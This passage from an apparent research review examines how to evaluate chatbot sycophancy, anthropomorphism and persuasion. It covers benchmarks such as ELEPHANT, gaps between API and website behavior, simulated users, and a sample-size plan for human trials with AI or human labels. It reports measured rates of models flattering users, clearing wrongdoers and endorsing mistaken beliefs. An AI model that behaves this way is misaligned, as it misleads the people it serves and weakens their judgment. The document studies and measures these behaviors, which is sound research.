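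A more modest design could avoid lying to anyone. Participants would send one message a day, and an AI would draft two suitable replies that didn't claim experiences or feelings. For a random half of participants, a human volunteer would read the message and choose which reply to send, while software would choose for the rest. Researchers would tell everyone truthfully how their replies were written and chosen. The replies would be similar in both groups, especially if the software learned to choose as the volunteers did, but only one group would know that a person had read their messages. This would test whether people become more attached, or less lonely, when they know that a human is paying attention, but it would not test the effect of believing that a human is writing.

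## What do tests of the model alone miss?

Month-long trials with hundreds of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a chatbot, so most safety tests are *model-only evaluations*, which score a model's outputs without measuring any effect on a person. The tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts or has a second model play the user. Another model usually acts as judge, marking each reply for the behavior being tested.

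### ELEPHANT, step by step

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy. They base the concept on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of oneself that one wants others to accept. A sycophantic model protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge.

The benchmark first collects prompts. They include 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, all with replies written by people. The tested model answers each prompt once. GPT-4o then reads the answer and decides, yes or no, whether it validates the user's feelings or perspective, whether it is indirect where it could give clear guidance, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem. It judges the human replies in the same way. The score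 for each feature is

S = average over prompts of [s(model's reply) − s(human reply)],

where s is 1 if the judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. On the requests for advice, GPT-4o found validation in 72% of the models' replies and 22% of the human ones, so the average score for validation was 0.50. To check the judge, three people labelled 450 examples. For each feature, GPT-4o agreed with their majority at least 83% of the time.

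A fourth measure, moral sycophancy, needs no human replies. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. The tested model must then say whether the writer of each version is at fault or not. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother says "you know nothing", and in the retelling the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o judged neither of them at fault. On average, the 11 models cleared both sides in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

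A model that tossed a coin would clear both sides 25% of the time, and one that always found the person in the wrong would get a perfect score of zero. Someone who hears only one side of a quarrel may reasonably side with the person telling it, so some of the 48% may reflect one-sided stories rather than flattery.

The other three measures count features that are sometimes appropriate. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. When the researchers wrote deliberately cold replies to minimize all three scores, the replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they validated the user as much as the situation warranted. *FIGS* also objects that ELEPHANT scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect when a model gives a sound judgment and then abandons it because the user protests.

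A benchmark can also test different responses from those that users receive. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, an interface for programmers, while most people use a website or app that may add its own instructions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same ELEPHANT prompts to four models through both routes. The table shows the share of results they classed as sycophantic, pooled over the four measures and without subtracting a human rate.

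| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-5.3** | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek was the most sycophantic of the four through the API but only the third most sycophantic on the website. Its moral sycophancy was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% on the website. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may have contributed, but this wouldn't explain why the same company's API and website differ so much. Someone using API scores to choose the least flattering chatbot could pick the wrong one.

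### Tests with a simulated user

Companion-like behavior often develops over several messages, so a test of it needs somebody to keep the conversation going. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, gave this job to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their benchmark, AnthroBench, covers 14 behaviors that may make a chatbot seem human, such as claiming a childhood, expressing feelings or validating the user. The simulated user opens each of 960 conversations with a prepared message and then improvises until both sides have taken five turns. Three judge models label the tested model's messages, and a behavior counts as present if at least two of them find it. (The benchmark counts first-person pronouns directly.)

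All four models tested behaved similarly, often building relationships and using first-person pronouns. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test of single replies would have missed many of them.

Persuasion is harder to score from text because a judge model can flag manipulative language but can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers therefore usually measure persuasion in people, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* notes.

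### What an output score leaves out

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024, first circulated as *Beyond static AI evaluations*) that some harms lie in a text's effect and not in the text itself. A judge can identify a slur or a false statement by reading a reply, but researchers have to measure the person to establish that a friendly reply made them dependent. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues similarly found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy research did not evaluate human perception, even though sycophancy is defined by its relation to a human. Several of the experiments described above have since begun to measure that perception.

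The experiments on labels add a further condition, because the effect of a text can depend on who people think wrote it. Let m(x) be a model's reply to the message x. A benchmark reports

average of score(m(x)) over a fixed set of messages.

The effect on people who hold belief b about their partner is

average of effect(m(x), b) over the messages that people with belief b write.

The benchmark scores what the AI says instead of measuring its effect on people. It also leaves out whether people believe they are talking to an AI, and relies on the assumption that they would send the same messages either way.

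Each of these substitutions can hide something that the experiments found. In the warning-label study, all four groups talked to the same model with the same instructions, so a benchmark would have given that model a single score. The warnings reduced trust without clearly reducing influence. A developer looking only at the score would have missed the drop in trust, and one looking only at trust ratings might have concluded that the warnings made users safer.

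Tests of the model alone also miss how objective readers think the responder is. In Study 2b, flattery had a larger effect on readers who thought the responder was objective. If that link is causal, an advertisement that calls a chatbot impartial could make the chatbot's flattery more harmful even if its replies stayed the same.

People also write differently depending on whom they think they are writing to, as the tutoring and closeness experiments found. A benchmark made of long, personal Reddit posts may therefore inaccurately measure how a model treats people who reveal less when writing to a machine.

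Finally, a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture users ending a conversation early. In the sales experiment, calls were shorter when customers knew the caller was a machine. A transcript test would rate the sales pitch as if every customer had listened to the end. This could overstate the danger of a manipulative chatbot that discloses that it is an AI. It could also understate the danger of a flattering chatbot, if users who dislike flattery leave and those susceptible to it stay.

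### When an output score is enough

Model-only tests remain the right tool when the harm is in the output, as with toxic language or instructions for a crime. They may also be a fair proxy for effects on people, but only if somebody has measured how the effect changes with the score. Suppose that this relation is roughly a straight line for people with belief b:

effect = a(b) + k(b) × score.

The difference between two models is then

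k(b) × (score of model 1 − score of model 2).

The term a(b) cancels out, so a label can raise or lower everybody's response without affecting the comparison between models, unless it also changes the slope k. In a crossed design, a change in slope is the interaction between source and label.

By this standard, sycophancy is a fairly good candidate for model-only testing, because flattery had about the same effect under either label in Study 2b, though that comparison was imprecise. Ratings of feeling heard in the Bing experiment also showed almost no interaction with the label. Closeness is a worse candidate, because the advantage of the AI's answers nearly disappeared under the AI label. Chance could explain that change, but we can't assume that the answers have the same effect under both labels.

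The relation also has to be measured over the range in which real models differ. Ibrahim and colleagues checked AnthroBench by having 1,101 people talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructed to show many or few of the 14 behaviors. People rated the version showing many as more human-like (4.0 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). They also described it in more human terms afterwards, though that difference was less clear. This is good evidence that the benchmark measures something users notice. But the two versions differed much more than the four commercial models did, so the study doesn't show that users would notice the differences between the commercial models. Seeing a chatbot as human-like is also not a harm in itself.

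In their later experiments on sycophancy and social life, Ibrahim and colleagues used a benchmark, a judge model and participants' own reports to confirm that their sycophantic and neutral AIs differed. The three measures agreed, which supports using scores to tell such versions apart. But the comparison covers only two or three score levels, and effects on people may not rise steadily with the score. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking, for example, the moderate versions had the strongest effects, so a developer who assumed that a higher score always meant a higher risk would have ranked the versions wrongly.

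### Do simulated users react like people?

If simulated users reacted as real ones do, testers could measure effects without recruiting people. AnthroBench's simulated user was convincing on the surface, since crowdworkers rated it as more human-like than the models it talked to (4.46 against 3.47 out of 5). Other simulators have been easier to recognize as simulated, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that they often write messages that are too long and too polite. The politeness can affect the test if models give fuller answers to polite users.

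Simulated users can also sound human without reacting as humans do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compared the user's real next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same point in the conversation. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

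The simulator seemed to respond more to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken belief, the simulator disputed the endorsement 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, a user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator explained why it was wrong, contradicting the user it was supposed to imitate. A sycophancy test with such a simulated user would be too easy, because the simulator would object to flattery that a real person would welcome.

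These results are limited because challenges and endorsements were not randomly assigned, language models did the labelling, and two Claude simulators came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements. But those two simulators also pushed back far too often, after up to 50% of challenges. A simulator can therefore get the size of a difference about right and the overall rate of pushback wrong, or the reverse. The difference matters more for comparing labels.

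In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on people and on simulated copies of them. 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked and rated them. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using what that person had said about themselves two years earlier. The simulated participants put the four models in roughly the right order overall, but were much worse at predicting what a given individual would prefer. Compared with the real participants, they talked about different topics, were more influenced by where a model appeared on the screen, and resembled each other more. This suggests that simulators can help with a first comparison of models but not with finding the minority of users whom a model might harm.

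Neither study tested whether simulators respond to labels as people do. The users in Huang's data were all talking to ChatGPT, and the participants in *PRISM-X* all knew they were rating AI models. Researchers could test this by running simulators through a crossed experiment that people have already completed and comparing the label effects. They should use unpublished results, because a simulator trained on text about the Bing experiment might reproduce its findings from memory.

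Even then, telling a simulator "your partner is human" isn't the same as assigning a label at random. Huang, citing Lin and colleagues, notes that changing the prompt can change what sort of person the model simulates. A simulator told that it is confiding in an AI might start to play a lonelier or more technically minded user. The two simulated groups would then differ in who they were as well as in what they believed, a problem that random assignment solves with real people.

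### Evaluations with people

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that evaluators choose realistic scenarios, state how they expect an AI behavior to affect people, and then measure that effect. Evaluators can measure people's feelings and beliefs, what they do during and after the conversation, and the quality of what they produce with the AI. The researchers suggest using simulated users where a test could harm real ones, and records of real chats where a study needs scale. But chat records can't establish causes by themselves, and companies rarely share them.

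Laboratories and governments have since run several studies of this kind. Google DeepMind staff worked on AnthroBench and its test with 1,101 people. A team that included OpenAI staff analyzed millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveyed users about their emotional well-being. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped fund the warning-label study. Some of the institute's researchers also worked on *PRISM-X* and the four-week trial of relationship-seeking.

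*PRISM-X* also shows that adding people to an evaluation isn't enough if the researchers ask them only what they like. The team trained some models further on human preferences, and participants preferred these to a standard model. But the training also made the models more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. An evaluation based on users' ratings could therefore reward the behavior that a safety test is meant to catch.

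None of these studies told some participants that the AI was a person, and for some risks there would be little reason to. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much more harm a malicious person can do with an AI's help than without it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack knows it is an AI and can check whether the instructions work. Varying whether participants believe they are talking to an AI is more useful for risks such as fraud and emotional manipulation, where one product may present a model as an AI and another may present the same model as a person.

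### A plan for adding a belief condition

Suppose that a developer has trained a new version of a chatbot that scores lower on ELEPHANT than the old one, and wants to know whether it also has less influence on people who are in the wrong. The evaluation could have four groups:

| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | group 1 | group 2 |
| **New version** | group 3 | group 4 |

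Participants would rate how much they were in the right in a real quarrel, see the label, describe the quarrel and receive one written reply. A long live chat would be more realistic, but most people would soon recognize the AI and stop believing the human label. Both versions should also be told to write briefly and plainly, so that their style doesn't reveal the AI. Two more groups could chat live with each version, correctly labeled as an AI, to check whether the results hold for the real product.

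The main outcome would be the change in how right participants feel they are. The researchers should also ask whether participants intend to apologize, and a week later whether they did. They would report ratings of trust separately. To find out who leaves, they could offer everyone a second reply and pay them in full whether or not they want it. They could also run ELEPHANT's judge on the replies under each label to check whether differences in how people wrote had led the model to respond differently.

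After these questions, participants would say whether they thought a person, an AI, or a person using an AI had written the reply, and how sure they were. A random fifth could answer this before the researchers measure the main outcome, to test whether asking the question changes the results. The analysis would include all participants, whatever they answered, and the researchers would explain the deception at the end.

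The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, an ordinary two-sided test needs

n per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.15,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² = 2 × 7.85 / 0.0225 ≈ 700.

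*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* recruited 700 people per group on this basis. Exclusions left about 650, which reduced the chance of detecting such an effect to about 77%. An evaluator who wants 700 usable participants per group would need to recruit about 750.

That number assumes that everybody believes the label. If the label changes the beliefs of only a share c of participants, the required number is multiplied by 1/c². At 84%, the share in the policy-message experiment, detecting a belief effect of 0.15 takes about 990 people per group. At 45%, the lowest estimate for the "expert" label in the debates about conspiracy theories, it takes about 3,450. At one percentage point, the amount by which a notice changed beliefs about an obvious chatbot, it would take about seven million. It is therefore worth running a small pilot of the label first.

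The developer, however, mainly wants to know whether the new version's advantage is the same under both labels. This interaction is a difference between two differences, so it has twice the variance of a simple comparison. Detecting an interaction of 0.15 requires about 1,400 people in each of the four groups. Adjusting for the rating from before the chat can reduce this number. If that rating has a correlation of r with the final rating, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, which the pilot could check, 1,400 falls to about 710. At the $12 an hour paid in the warning-label study, four groups of that size would cost a little over $11,000 in wages for 20-minute sessions.

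The developer would need an equivalence test to show that the label makes no important difference. With bounds of 0.15 in either direction, the test requires slightly more people, about 780 per group with the same adjustment. If the new version passes, the developer has a reason to use the benchmark alone for later versions that write in a similar way. The developer would need to repeat the evaluation once the model's style or the public's idea of an AI had changed.
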